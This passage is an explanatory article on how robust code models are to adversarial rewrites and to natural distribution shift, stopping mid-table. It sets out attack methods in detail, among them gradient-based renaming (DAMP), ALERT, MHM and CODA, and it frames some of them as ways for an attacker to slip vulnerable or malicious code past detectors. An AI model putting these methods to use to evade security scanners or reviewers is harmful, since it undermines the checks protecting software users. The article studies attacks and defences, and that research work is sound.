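# Robustness of code models to adversarial inputs and to natural distribution shift

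## What the two kinds of test measure

A code model is a machine-learning model that takes program code as input, produces it, or does both. Code-understanding models label or describe code. Some predict a function's name from its body or summarise it in a line of English, some classify functions as vulnerable or safe, and clone detectors estimate the probability that two pieces of code do the same thing. Code-generating models write code from an English description or a half-finished function. In issue repair, they start from a bug report and the repository it concerns. A program called a scaffold turns the model into an agent by giving it tools, files and repeated turns, and a run succeeds if the agent's patch passes the tests that define the fix.

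Researchers test code models for two kinds of robustness, which Dong, Hu and colleagues (2024) call adversarial robustness and natural robustness in *GenCode*, a paper on enlarging training sets. Adversarial robustness is the ability to withstand inputs that someone has altered to make the model fail. Natural robustness is performance under natural distribution shift, which is a difference between training code and test code that arises from ordinary development, such as a change of author, project, period, library or task. Both kinds of test produce a percentage of failures, and the two percentages are easy to confuse. The adversarial percentage is usually a worst case over many versions of the same program, while the natural percentage is usually an average over different programs.

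### A program and its rewrite

Most tests of adversarial robustness use semantics-preserving transformations, which rewrite a program without changing its observable behaviour. The review *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (2025) found that the vast majority of the studies it covered use them. The Python function below removes the first occurrence of a character from a text. It is adapted from an example in *ReCode* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark for code-generating models.

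```python
def drop_first(text, ch):
    result = text
    for i in range(len(result)):
        if result[i] == ch:
            result = result[:i] + result[i+1:]
            break
    return result
```

Here is the same function after two rewrites:

```python
def drop_first(text, ch):
    lines = text
    i = 0
    while i < len(lines):
        if lines[i] == ch:
            lines = lines[:i] + lines[i+1:]
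            break
        i = i + 1
    return lines
```

The local variable `result` is now called `lines`, and a while loop has replaced the for loop. Both versions return the same text for every input, so a model that summarises the function or looks for bugs in it should give the same answer for both.

Papers differ on what counts as observable. *A Jagged Frontier* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a study of repair agents, requires that on every input the two programs return the same value or raise the same exception, and have the same externally observable effects. If one halts, the other must too. *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code* (Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues, 2020) counts inserting print statements as a semantics-preserving transformation. Printing is an external effect, so this transformation would not meet the stricter condition. In the paper's example,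 a model called code2seq correctly named a Java method `indexOfTarget`, but predicted `search` after some logging lines were added.

Random rewriting applies randomly chosen transformations without using the model's output. An adversarial example is an input found by searching for a change that makes a given model fail even though the correct answer stays the same. Some searches try candidate changes and keep the ones that work, while others use the model's gradient to find a variable name that makes it fail.

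### How researchers check that behaviour is unchanged

Renaming variables and adding dead code (statements with no effect on the program) are safe without any analysis of what the program does, so Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019) used only these two rewrites in *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*. Most other rewrites, including the loop rewrite above, do need analysis. `range(len(result))` fixes the number of iterations before the loop starts, while `while i < len(lines)` checks the length again before each iteration. The two versions agree only because the function leaves the loop as soon as it has shortened the text. Without the `break`, the `for` version crashes on the text "aba" with the character "a", and the `while` version returns "b".

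No general procedure can decide whether any two programs are equivalent, as Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues (2025) note in *Auto-SPT*, citing Rice's 1953 theorem. The usual substitute is to run both programs on a set of test inputs and compare the results. Hooda and colleagues had a language model invent 20 new transformations and write the code to apply them. For each transformation, they counted how many of 1,000 programs had their text changed and still passed their unit tests. The counts ranged from 11 to 840.

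Passing tests is evidence of equivalence but doesn't prove it. Mahmud and colleagues applied each of their 14 transformations at every possible place in three Python projects with about 43,000 tests in total, and every test kept its outcome. They acknowledge that this evidence is limited by what the tests cover. They then combine several transformations in one repository without rerunning the tests, reasoning that if each step preserves behaviour, the whole sequence does. This is true if each transformation is safe on any code, but they tested each one only alone and on the original code. That the combinations preserve behaviour is therefore an inference, though a plausible one for small local edits.

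Transformations published as semantic-preserving do not always preserve a program's behaviour. Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025), in *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, took 39 of them from the code released with four earlier publications, ran them on C and C++ functions and read up to 20 of the results for each. They found changes in behaviour in 23. They found no errors in the other 16, but those may still have errors that this check missed.

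Faulty rewrites distort adversarial tests more than tests that use random rewrites. If a rewrite changes what the program does, the correct answer may change too, and a model that answers correctly for the changed program is marked wrong. With random rewriting, an occasional faulty variant shifts the average a little. An adversarial search keeps the variants that the model fails, so it tends to select those whose apparent failures are artefacts of a faulty rewrite.

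English instructions can't be executed, so people have to judge whether an altered prompt still means the same thing. Wang and colleagues had annotators check their altered prompts, and the annotators judged that over 90% kept their meaning. For some of the rest, a different program may have been a reasonable response.

### Four error rates

Let f be the model, x a program and y the correct answer. The loss L(f(x), y) measures how wrong the output is. In the simplest case it is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, so its mean is the share of inputs on which the model fails. For a code-generating model, a failure is a program that does not pass its tests. Let P be the distribution the training examples come from, Q some other distribution of code, and T a set of semantics-preserving transformations. A single transformation in T can be a sequence of several rewrites.

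| Error | Definition |
|---|---|
| Clean error | Mean of L(f(x), y) over examples (x, y) from P |
| Random-rewriting error | Mean of L(f(t(x)), y) over examples from P and over transformations t drawn at random from T |
| Adversarial error | Mean over examples from P of the maximum of L(f(t(x)), y) over all t in T |
| Shift error | Mean of L(f(x), y) over examples (x, y) from Q |

For the same T, adversarial error is never below random-rewriting error. For each program, the largest loss over all t in T is at least as large as any weighted average of those losses, so the inequality also holds after averaging over P.

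Viallard, Vidot and colleagues (2021), in *A PAC-Bayes Analysis of Adversarial Robustness*, prove the same ordering for classifiers whose inputs are numerical vectors with noise added. They also define an intermediate quantity, the chance that at least one of n random perturbations makes the model fail. It equals the random error when n = 1, never decreases as n grows, and never exceeds the adversarial error. The reasoning doesn't depend on the inputs being vectors, so it also applies to programs. Wang and colleagues use a measure of this kind when they count a model as robust on a prompt only if it solves all s randomly altered versions.

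Ramakrishnan and colleagues measured how much the effects of random and adversarial changes can differ. Their models predicted a method's name from its body, scored by F1, which combines precision and recall. Most of their transformations require a new name or string, which they chose either at random or by using the model's gradient to find a damaging one. On the unmodified programs, seq2seq (a general text model) scored 37.8 and code2seq, which works on the program's syntax tree, scored 41.4. The table shows how many F1 points the models lost under five of the eight transformations.

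| Transformation | seq2seq, random | seq2seq, gradient | code2seq, random | code2seq, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add dead code | 4.0 | 7.7 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| Insert a print statement | 2.7 | 6.1 | 3.8 | 10.2 |
| Wrap the body in try/catch | 2.5 | 9.4 | 1.4 | 7.8 |
| Rename a parameter | 0.3 | 3.0 | 0.3 | 4.7 |
| Unroll a while loop | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Renaming a parameter has almost no effect in the random columns, but it lowers code2seq's score by nearly five points under search. Unrolling a loop leaves no gap to fill, so its random and search results match. When the gradient-based adversary could also pick the most damaging of the eight transformations for each program, code2seq's score fell from 41.4 to 24.6.

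If T includes leaving the program unchanged, adversarial error cannot be lower than clean error, but random-rewriting error can, because a rewrite sometimes makes the task easier. *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Neural Program Repair with Natural Robustness Testing* (2024) gives an example in which the repair model RepairLlama failed to fix a bug in a condition made of two `isNaN` checks. After a transformation stored the condition's value in a variable called `ret`, the model could fix the bug by negating that variable.

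Shift error has no fixed order relative to clean error and adversarial error, as two hypothetical models show. The first guesses what a function does purely from its variable names. Its shift error is low on a new project whose developers use conventional names, but a search for misleading names can make it fail nearly every time. The second ignores names but has only seen code written for one library. Renaming never affects it, so its adversarial error equals its clean error when T is limited to renaming, but it may fail constantly on code for a different library.

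The exception is a Q built by replacing each program x in P with one of its T-variants, t(x). Shift error on such a Q cannot exceed adversarial error on P, since no replacement is worse than the worst one. Shift error equals random-rewriting error if the replacements follow the same random rule that defines random-rewriting error, and it equals adversarial error if every replacement is the worst variant. In *Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning*, Tu, Zhang and Tao (2018) prove in general form that adversarial error on P equals ordinary error on a distribution made up of each input's worst variant. That distribution depends on the model, so two models under attack are in effect evaluated on different test sets.

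*Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization* (2020) has a lemma in which adversarial error is the highest ordinary error over all distributions within a fixed distance of the original. The distance limits how far each single input may move, so the lemma does not show that adversarial testing covers distribution shift in general. Code from another company does different things with different libraries, which a few edits to the training programs would not produce, so the bound does not cover it.

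### How the search budget sets the result

Suppose each rewritten variant of a program makes the model fail with probability 5%, independently of the other variants. The random-rewriting error is then 5%, however many variants one draws. A search that tries 20 variants of each program and needs only one failure will find one for 1 − 0.95^20 of the programs, or about 64%. For the same model, the figure would be 23% with 5 variants and over 99% with 100.

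At the opposite extreme from independence, 5% of programs fail on every variant and the other 95% fail on none. The error rate under random rewriting is again 5%, but a search also finds failures for only 5% of programs, however many variants it tries. Real models presumably fall between these extremes, and results from a related problem are consistent with this. In *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026), a language model wrote attack probes against code that GPT-5.4 had generated. One probe per task exposed a vulnerability in 20.17% of tasks, and 10 to 20 probes did so in 40.34%. If each probe had independently had a 20.17% chance of success, ten probes would have exposed a vulnerability in nearly 90% of tasks. These probes attacked finished programs rather than rewriting a model's input, so the figures illustrate the pattern but do not give a rate for code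 models.

Most adversarial studies report an attack success rate. *A Small Leak Sinks All* (2025) gives the standard formula, which divides the number of inputs the model classified correctly before the attack but wrongly after it by the number it classified correctly before. The rate leaves out inputs the model already got wrong, so it is not the same as the adversarial error. With clean error c and success rate a, the share of all inputs on which the model fails either before or after the attack is c + (1 − c)a. For example, a model with 20% clean error and a 50% attack success rate fails on 60% of inputs.

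An attack's success rate means little without the number of queries it made to the model. *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code* (2023) compared five attacks on this measure. In one comparison on CodeBERT, an early pre-trained code model, the attack ACCENT made about 36 queries on average and ALERT about 566. Success rates were often higher when attacks made more queries. They were also higher for programs with more identifiers, since each identifier gives the attack another name to change. A model can therefore look more fragile when tested on long functions than on short ones.

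An agent may succeed on a repository in one run and fail on the same repository in the next. If it fails 5% of the time by chance, the worst of 20 runs will be a failure for 64% of tasks, even when all 20 variants are identical copies. Mahmud and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the average of 20 runs on the original repository with the average of one run on each of 20 variants.

Finally, some studies count changed answers rather than errors. The 16 transformations that passed the check by Hort and colleagues changed the verdicts of two vulnerability detectors in 49% of cases. Some of those changes may have corrected wrong verdicts, so the error rate did not necessarily rise by 49 percentage points.

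### Who needs which number

Worst-case error matters when someone is trying to fool the model. Yefet and colleagues consider a developer who slips malicious code past a detector, or a bug past a bug-finding model. The developer can try many variants offline and needs only one to work, so a low error rate under random rewriting is weak evidence that the model is safe. A failed search for a damaging rewrite is stronger evidence, but it doesn't prove the model robust. Ramakrishnan and colleagues prove that finding the most damaging sequence of transformations is PSPACE-hard in general, which in practice rules out exact answers, so every measured adversarial error is a lower bound on the true one. Random testing gives an even weaker lower bound. Mahmud and colleagues describe their random results as a lower bound, noting that an adversary guided by feedback could only do more damage.

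A team that wants to run a model on its own ordinary code needs to know the model's average error on that code, which is the shift error with Q set to the team's repositories. A 64% attack success rate may be accurate and still be almost useless for estimating that error, because nobody on the team picks variable names to defeat the model. A few hundred labelled examples from the team's own projects would give a better estimate, as would, failing that, a benchmark that holds out whole projects or later periods.

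The two concerns sometimes overlap. Hooda and colleagues observe that real code passes through automatic formatters, minifiers and compilers, which rewrite it without changing its function. A formatter applies the same transformation to every program, so a team whose code goes through one can run it over the test set and measure the model's error directly.

*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) proposes a compromise between the average and worst case, counting an input as a failure only if more than a chosen share ρ of its perturbations mislead the model. The two models from the budget example, which had the same random-rewriting error of 5%, score differently on this measure. If T is large and ρ is 10%, the model whose failures are spread evenly has almost no failing inputs, because only about 5% of the variants of any one program mislead it. The model whose failures are concentrated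 still fails on 5% of inputs. If ρ is 1%, the first model fails on nearly 100% of inputs and the second still fails on 5%.

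## Renaming variables to mislead a model

Renaming a local variable is about the smallest change possible to a program, and it became the standard way to attack code models. *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code* lists 12 attacks, ten of which rename identifiers. Some choose the new name by following the model's gradient, others by using changes in its confidence, and a few allow only names that a developer could plausibly have written. The experiments date from 2019 to 2023 and used models that are small by current standards, so the reported success rates are not estimates for today's large language models.

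### Following the gradient to a new name

Yefet and colleagues call their method DAMP, for Discrete Adversarial Manipulation of Programs. Training a neural network adjusts its weights in small steps that lower the loss. DAMP keeps the weights fixed and instead changes the input in the direction that lowers the loss for a wrong answer.

A name can't change "a little", because there is nothing halfway between `array` and `list`. DAMP gets around this by writing the name as a one-hot vector v, with one entry for every name in the model's vocabulary: 1 for the current name and 0 for all the others. The model's loss varies smoothly with these entries, so it has a gradient with respect to them. Let c be the program, θ the weights, J the training loss and y_bad the label the attacker wants. One step of the attack is

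v′ = v − η · ∇ᵥ J(θ, c, y_bad)

where η is the step size. The result assigns a number to every name in the vocabulary, and the attacker takes the name with the highest one. A targeted attack, which aims for one particular wrong answer, then runs as follows:

1. Pick a variable in the program and a target label.
2. Compute the loss as if the target label were correct.
3. Take the gradient of that loss with respect to the variable's one-hot vector, and choose the new name from v′.
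4. Rename the variable everywhere it occurs and run the model on the result.
5. Stop if the model now predicts the target. Otherwise repeat from step 2, starting from the new name.

The gradient's entry for a name estimates how the loss would change if the variable moved towards that name, so a single gradient computation ranks the whole vocabulary. The estimate is reliable only for tiny moves, and swapping one name for another is a large move, so the attack has to check each candidate against the model and may need several rounds. Yefet and colleagues attacked code2vec, a model that predicts a Java method's name from its body, by trying the two best names at each step for at most two steps. The search tried at most six new names for a variable and took a few seconds at most.

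An untargeted attack succeeds if the model makes any wrong prediction. It uses the correct label in the loss and adds the gradient instead of subtracting it, which makes the correct prediction less likely. Both attacks also work without changing the existing code. The attacker declares an unused variable with a random name, then searches for a better name in the same way.

The paper opens with a Java method that sorts an array of integers. The table lists code2vec's predictions for it after various changes that don't affect what the method does.

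| Change | Predicted name | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | `sort` | 98.54% |
| Rename `array` to `ttypes` | `contains` | 99.97% |
| Rename `array` to `mstyleids` | `get` | 99.99% |
| Rename `array` to `possiblematches` | `indexOf` | 86.99% |
| Declare an unused `int upperhexdigits` | `escape` | 100% |

Every row still has the loops, the comparison and the swap that make this a sorting method. Some of the new names make sense as clues, since a variable called `possiblematches` probably appears in search methods, and `upperhexdigits` in methods that escape special characters.

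### How often the attack works

The tests used only methods that code2vec had named correctly. Untargeted renaming changed the prediction for 94% of them, and adding an unused variable did so for about 78%. Renaming probably changes more predictions because the new name appears everywhere the old one did, whereas the unused variable appears once.

Much of that 94% doesn't depend on the gradient. When Yefet and colleagues drew the same number of names at random from the training vocabulary, renaming still changed the prediction for about 66% of methods, so choosing names by gradient added about 28 points.

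Targeted attacks are harder. The abstract's success rate of "up to 89%" is for `mergeFrom`, the easiest of ten randomly chosen target labels. The rate for the other nine ranged from 17% to 52%, and the average over all ten was about 39%. When the attack added an unused variable instead of renaming an existing one, the average was about 17%.

The most informative comparison is with a baseline that uses only the training data, not the model. For each variable name, it calculates the share of the name's appearances in the training data that fall in methods with the target label, then picks the name with the highest share. The baseline succeeded for 91% of methods when the target was `mergeFrom`, slightly more than DAMP. It beat DAMP on four of the ten targets, and its success rate averaged about 28%. An attacker with only the training data could therefore mislead the model on many methods by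 exploiting shortcuts, which are surface features, such as variable names, that predict the answer in the training data but do not determine it.

Shortcuts of this kind don't explain every successful attack. Yefet and colleagues also attacked two graph neural networks, which process a program as a network of linked nodes, on the task of filling a blank in a C# program with the right variable. In one example, renaming a local variable from `destination` to `scsqbhj` in a different method from the one with the blank made the model choose `SourceType` instead of `DestinationType`. The code still compiled, so the wrong choice would have been a real bug. `scsqbhj` is gibberish, and it is hard to see what label it could have been associated with in training.

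Untargeted attacks succeeded on 42% of examples for the graph network GGNN and 16% for another, GNN-FiLM. Randomly changing the characters in a name succeeded on about 4% for both. The graph networks choose among at most five variables, while code2vec chooses among about 200,000 method names, which gives an attack far more wrong answers to reach. The graph networks' lower rates therefore don't prove that they are better at analyzing code than code2vec.

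Yefet and colleagues then tried several defences on code2vec. The F1 scores below start at 100 because the test set contains only methods that the undefended model got right.

| Defence | F1 without attack | Untargeted renaming attacks resisted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 6.0% |
| Hide variable names at test time only | 80.0 | 100% |
| Hide variable names in training and testing | 90.4 | 100% |
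| Hide the one name least like the others | 97.9 | 74.4% |
| Adversarial training | 95.0 | 68.8% |
| Fine-tuning on adversarial examples | 85.1 | 13.6% |

A model trained without any variable names still scored 90.4, so the rest of the code contained enough information for most of these methods. The ordinary model relied on the names anyway. Filtering out the name that doesn't fit the rest of the code appears to give the best trade-off in the table, but it was tested only against an attacker who didn't know about the filter. An attacker who did could restrict the search to names that resemble the rest of the code, and later attacks do something close to this.

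### Several transformations at once

An attacker need not stop at one change. Ramakrishnan and colleagues define a k-adversary, which applies a sequence of k transformations to a program and looks for the sequence that does the most damage. In the notation used earlier for adversarial error, with w for the model's weights and Qᵏ for all sequences of length k, it solves

max over q in Qᵏ of L(w, q(x), y)

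The search has two parts. The first goes through sequences of transformations, such as "add dead code, then rename a parameter". Each sequence leaves holes where names or strings have to go, and the second part fills them using a version of DAMP's gradient step. Eight transformations give 32,768 sequences of length five (k = 5), too many to try on every program, so the test samples ten and keeps the one the model handles worst.

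Adversarial training uses the same maximum inside the training objective. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the training programs. Adversarial training minimises the average of each program's worst-case loss:

min over w of E[ max over q in Qᵏ of L(w, q(x), y) ]

Solving this exactly would be far too slow, so Ramakrishnan and colleagues take several shortcuts. They train only against k = 1. They prepare all the programs with holes in advance, and for seq2seq they recompute the damaging names only once per pass through the data. For each batch of programs, they pick the single transformation that hurts the batch most, instead of the worst one for each program. In the loss, they weight ordinary examples by 0.4 and adversarial ones by 0.6 to protect accuracy on unmodified code.

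They compare this with data augmentation, which adds transformed copies of the training examples without checking which ones are hard for the model. The table shows F1 scores for seq2seq on java-small, a set of Java methods, under five conditions.

| Training | No attack | 1 change, random name | 5 changes, random names | 1 change, gradient | 5 changes, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37.8 | 29.5 | 18.8 | 23.3 | 11.5 |
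| Data augmentation | 38.8 | 33.8 | 31.7 | 27.8 | 23.5 |
| Adversarial, random names | 40.0 | 33.6 | 30.4 | 27.5 | 21.7 |
| Adversarial, gradient | 40.7 | 34.8 | 31.3 | 32.0 | 26.3 |

The drop from 37.8 to 29.5 is larger than random rewriting would cause, because only the names are random in the "random" columns. The adversary still picks the most damaging of the transformations it tries. With random names, no single transformation lowered seq2seq's score by more than 4.0 points, but letting the adversary choose among the eight lowered it by 8.3.

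Adversarial training raised the score under a gradient-guided change from 23.3 to 32.0. It also helped against five changes, though the model had trained against only one. Whether it is worth the extra computation depends on the attacker. Against random names, plain augmentation did almost as well on this model, and adversarial training had a clear advantage only when the name was chosen using the gradient. Augmentation did not help code2seq, whose score under a gradient-guided change was 24.6 with ordinary training, 23.4 with augmentation and 31.6 with adversarial training.

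Robust training usually lowers accuracy on unmodified inputs somewhat, but here the score without attack rose from 37.8 to 40.7. Ramakrishnan and colleagues used only 150,000 of the dataset's roughly 500,000 training methods, so the transformed versions may simply have made up for missing data. All the tests also used the same eight transformations as the training, so it is unclear how the models would handle others.

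These results seem hard to reconcile with DAMP's 94%. In the same experiments, a gradient-guided change to one local variable lowered seq2seq's F1 by only 2.2 points and code2seq's by 2.5. Several differences in set-up favour a smaller drop. Ramakrishnan and colleagues picked the variable at random and tried one new name, while DAMP tried up to six. Their score averages over all methods, including those the model already got wrong, and gives partial credit for a predicted name that shares words with the right one. The models also differ, since code2vec treats each variable name as a single unit while seq2seq splits it into words. DAMP's 94% is therefore better evidence about code2vec than about neural code models in general.

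### Letting the model abstain and read less

Bielik and Vechev (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness for Code*, found that adversarial training alone was too weak. Their models predict types in JavaScript and TypeScript programs, such as whether a variable holds a number or a string. The attacker may rename identifiers, restructure expressions, and make changes that alter the program's behaviour but not its types, such as replacing the number 2 with 7. They define robustness as the share of predictions that stay correct under every modification they try.

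By this measure, five ordinary models with accuracies between 82.6% and 89.3% were only 45% to 52% robust. Adversarial training raised robustness by 0.2 to 7 points. Bielik and Vechev attribute the low robustness to the amount of code the models read. If a prediction depends on a whole file of several hundred lines, an edit anywhere in the file can change it.

Their remedy adds two things to adversarial training. The model can abstain when it is unsure, so it doesn't have to learn the hardest cases, and a filter removes most of the program before the model processes it. They represent the program as a graph, use the model's gradients to find which nodes matter for a prediction, and keep the fewest connections that still link those nodes to the place where the type is needed. For example, the model can predict the type that `parseInt(hex, radix)` returns just from the fact that it is a call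 to `parseInt` with two arguments. The filter can therefore remove the name `hex`, so that renaming the variable no longer affects the prediction.

They then repeat the process. Each model annotates the types it predicts with high confidence, and the next model trains on the rest and can use those annotations. A final model predicts all the remaining types. This raised their best system's robustness from 52.1% to 67.0% and its accuracy from 86.7% to 87.7%. These figures imply that the attack success rate fell from about 40% to about 24%.

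Accuracy and robustness look much better if the system may abstain permanently. One version was 99.9% accurate and almost perfectly robust, but it abstained on about 70% of cases. Abstaining counts as robust, so a model that never answered would count as 100% robust. A stricter measure is the share of cases where the model gives the right type and keeps giving it under every modification tried, which works out at about 26%. That may be good enough for a tool that fills in types where it can and leaves the rest blank. It would be a poor basis for a vulnerability scanner, because an attacker benefits from making the scanner abstain.

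### Names that also make sense to people

A careful developer would not choose a name like `ttypes` or `scsqbhj`. In *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) argue that such names disqualify an attack, because adversarial code should read naturally to a programmer, just as an adversarial image has to look unchanged to a person. They add that code with bizarre names may never reach the codebase, citing a finding that reviewers rejected 21.7% of patches in the Eclipse and Mozilla projects because of bad identifier names or broken coding conventions.

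Yang and colleagues mainly criticize MHM, an attack that Zhang and colleagues published in 2020. MHM picks a variable, proposes a random replacement from a fixed collection of names, and uses the model's confidence to decide whether to keep it. In one C function, it renamed `buffer` to `qmp_async_cmd_handler`. Yang and colleagues' attack, ALERT, fooled the model on the same function by renaming `buffer` to `queue`.

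ALERT needs only the model's predictions and confidence, not its gradients. It first builds a list of plausible names for each variable. CodeBERT and the related GraphCodeBERT were trained to guess masked-out tokens in code, so they can propose names that fit a gap. ALERT collects 60 proposals for each place where the variable occurs and keeps the 30 whose internal representations are closest to that of the original name.

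ALERT then searches these lists, starting with the most important variables. To measure a variable's importance, it replaces one occurrence at a time with an "unknown" token and adds up the resulting drops in the model's confidence in the correct answer. It tries every name on the most important variable's list and stops if one changes the prediction. If none does, it keeps the name that lowered the confidence most and moves on to the next variable.

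This greedy search can miss names that mislead the model only in combination, so a genetic algorithm runs if the greedy search fails. Each candidate is a list of replacements, such as "a becomes x, b stays b". The algorithm starts from candidates that change one variable each, using the best names the greedy search found. In every round, it combines pairs of candidates or changes a name at random, then keeps the candidates that lower the model's confidence most.

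Four programmers who were not among the authors compared 100 short C functions side by side with altered versions in which the changed names were highlighted. They rated the statement "The new variable name looks natural and preserves the original meaning" from 1 to 5. ALERT averaged 3.95. MHM averaged 1.86 according to the paper's results section, though the introduction gives 2.18. When MHM had to choose names from ALERT's lists, it scored only slightly below ALERT, so the higher ratings come from the lists and not from the search.

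The study had only four raters, but the gap was wide and all four agreed on its direction. A bigger limitation is that the question they answered combined two properties. One was whether the new name preserves the old one's meaning, and a reviewer who has never seen `buffer` can't judge that about `queue`. The study shows that ALERT's names are reasonable substitutes when people see both versions, but it doesn't test whether reviewers would accept the altered code without seeing the original.

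With both attacks restricted to natural names, ALERT was the stronger one. The table gives attack success rates.

| Task | CodeBERT, MHM | CodeBERT, ALERT | GraphCodeBERT, MHM | GraphCodeBERT, ALERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability detection | 35.7% | 53.6% | 55.2% | 77.0% |
| Clone detection | 20.1% | 27.8% | 3.4% | 8.0% |
| Identifying the author | 19.3% | 35.8% | 32.1% | 61.5% |

Both models initially detected clones with an accuracy of about 97%, but vulnerabilities with only about 64%. Since that is barely better than guessing, many of their correct predictions about vulnerabilities were probably made with low confidence, so a small change to the input is enough to flip them.

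Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on ALERT's adversarial examples. CodeBERT then correctly classified 87.6% of the attacks that had succeeded before fine-tuning, and GraphCodeBERT 92.3%. A new search against the fine-tuned models could find different names that work, so these figures don't show how well the models would resist a determined attacker.

### Does naturalness matter?

Whether the new variable names need to look plausible depends on who reads the code. An attacker trying to slip a vulnerability into an open-source project has to get past human reviewers, who might become suspicious of a name like `qmp_async_cmd_handler`. If the code only goes through an automatic malware filter, the attacker can use any name that compiles.

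Whether renaming should change a model's output also depends on the task. New names cannot change whether a function has a buffer overflow, because that depends on the code's behaviour. They can change how the code should be summarised, since names help readers understand what it is for. The developers of ACCENT, another renaming attack, concede that if the new names differ greatly from the old ones, people may reasonably expect a different summary. *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code* reports results that support this. When MHM could change only the method's own name and parameters, it defeated CodeBERT's summaries in up to 89% of cases, compared with at most 35% when it could change only names in one type of statement, such as loops or conditions. A person summarising a method with a misleading name might also get it wrong.

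The study ran its five attacks on three models (CodeBERT, CodeGPT and PLBART) and three tasks (clone detection, vulnerability detection and summarisation). The averages over all nine model-task combinations were as follows.

| Attack | How it changes the code | Success rate | Queries per program |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHM | Random names, kept or dropped by confidence | 57.8% | 1,614 |
| WIR-Random | Random names, most important variables first | 38.8% | 213 |
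| ACCENT | Names with similar representations | 36.4% | 160 |
| ALERT | Names predicted from context | 20.3% | 1,946 |
| StyleTransfer | No renaming; changes loops, adds logging or dead code | 12.1% | 446 |

Here MHM beats ALERT by a wide margin, the reverse of what Yang and colleagues reported. The results are compatible because this time MHM could use any name. For clone detection with CodeBERT, on data filtered in the same way, MHM succeeded 47% of the time with any name allowed and 20% when Yang and colleagues restricted it to natural names. The two studies aren't strictly comparable, since ALERT's own success rate on this task was 28% in one and 14% in the other. Still, the pattern suggests that ALERT has the better search, but that its restricted lists of names lower its success rate more than the better search raises it.

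Among the renaming attacks, the two that use random names also produced the least natural code. The study assessed naturalness with four automatic measures rather than human judges: the share of identifiers changed, the share of all tokens changed, the number of character edits, and the similarity between CodeBERT's representations of the old and new code. Some link between attack success and low similarity is built into the last measure, because a change that moves CodeBERT's representation a long way is also more likely to change its prediction. ALERT also has an advantage on this measure because it selects names by a similar kind of closeness.

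### Strange names and misleading names

*An Extensive Study* suggests that MHM may succeed because unnatural names produce out-of-distribution code, which is unlike anything in the training data and which models tend to handle badly. The study doesn't test this idea, but the older experiments offer some support. Random names alone changed two thirds of code2vec's predictions, and hiding the name least like the others blocked most of DAMP's attacks. The gibberish that misled the graph networks is also consistent with this explanation.

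The strangeness of the substituted names can't be the whole explanation, because strangeness alone would cause errors without determining which wrong answer the model gives. Attackers who counted names in the training data could often choose code2vec's wrong answer by using names typical of the target label.

Tian, Chen and Jin (2023), in *Code Difference Guided Adversarial Example Generation for Deep Code Models*, built an attack on this second mechanism. Their method, CODA, takes the class the model ranks second for a program and finds training examples of that class. It then makes the program more like those examples without changing its behaviour, first by altering its structure and then by using their variable names. In their example, CodeBERT recognised a sorting function with 96.5% confidence, and its second choice was a palindrome checker. CODA replaced the for loops with while loops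 and renamed `a` and `n` to `t` and `len`, as in a palindrome checker from the training set. CodeBERT then classified the sorting function as a palindrome checker with 90.9% confidence.

That rewritten function would look normal to a programmer, since `t` and `len` are ordinary names and while loops are ordinary code. Across 15 combinations of model and task, CODA found 72.5% more failures than ALERT on average and took about half the time, 197 hours against 375. CODA does better because it searches a few names and structures already associated with a particular wrong answer, instead of the whole vocabulary.

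A defence that filters out unusual names may catch `qmp_async_cmd_handler` but would not catch `len`, which is an ordinary name. To resist CODA, a model has to rely less on names and loop styles as evidence of what a function does. Fine-tuning on CODA's examples removed about 74% of the failures that CODA had revealed and 66% of those that ALERT had revealed.

### What the attacker needs from the model

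DAMP needs gradients, which an attacker can compute only with access to the model's weights. MHM and ALERT need the model's confidence in the correct answer. A large language model that returns only text provides neither. An attacker could estimate the model's confidence by repeating each query, but ALERT averages 1,946 queries, so sending each one 20 times would take nearly 39,000 calls for a single program. If the model's weights are downloadable, an attacker can compute both the gradients and the confidence directly.

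Yang and colleagues add that DAMP doesn't apply to models like CodeBERT, which split names into pieces. This is true of the original DAMP, which swaps whole names, but Ramakrishnan and colleagues had already run a gradient attack on a model that splits names into words.

Yefet and colleagues suggest that an attacker could also query a closed model, train an imitation on its answers, and use adversarial examples that fool the imitation against the original. This only works if the examples transfer between the two models, and their evidence for that is weak. They found a few reusable tricks, such as an unused variable called `introsorter` that made code2vec label several unrelated methods `sort`. But a name that worked on one program generally didn't work on others, and they found no significant sign that examples transferred between models trained on the same data.

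## Code from other programmers, projects and periods

Even without an attack, the code a model receives differs from its training data because other people wrote it. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2022) built the *CodeS* benchmark from solutions to programming-contest problems to measure how much accuracy models lose on such code.

### Five ways to split contest solutions

The models in CodeS are classifiers that identify which contest problem a program solves. The Python75 dataset contains accepted Python solutions to 75 problems from the contest site AtCoder. Java250-S and Python800-S come from IBM's CodeNet collection and contain 300 solutions per problem, for 250 and 800 problems respectively.

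Hu and colleagues put some solutions in an out-of-distribution test set and divided the rest at random between a training set and an in-distribution test set. They used five rules to choose the out-of-distribution programs:

- Task: all the programs that solve certain randomly chosen problems (10 of the 75 in Python75).
- Programmer: for each problem, the submissions of randomly chosen programmers.
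- Time: for each problem, the newest submissions. Only Python75 has the dates this requires.
- Token frequency: for each problem, the files that use tokens rarely found in the other solutions. A token is a unit such as a name, an operator or a bracket.
- Syntax tree: for each problem, the files whose grammatical structure is furthest from the rest. The rule measures the distance between each file's syntax tree and every other file's, then picks the files with the largest averages.

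The table shows accuracy on Python75 for a small convolutional network trained from scratch and for CodeBERT, which Hu and colleagues fine-tuned on the same programs. The first row is a control in which they chose the "out-of-distribution" programs at random.

| Split | Convolutional, in-distribution | Convolutional, out-of-distribution | CodeBERT, in-distribution | CodeBERT, out-of-distribution |
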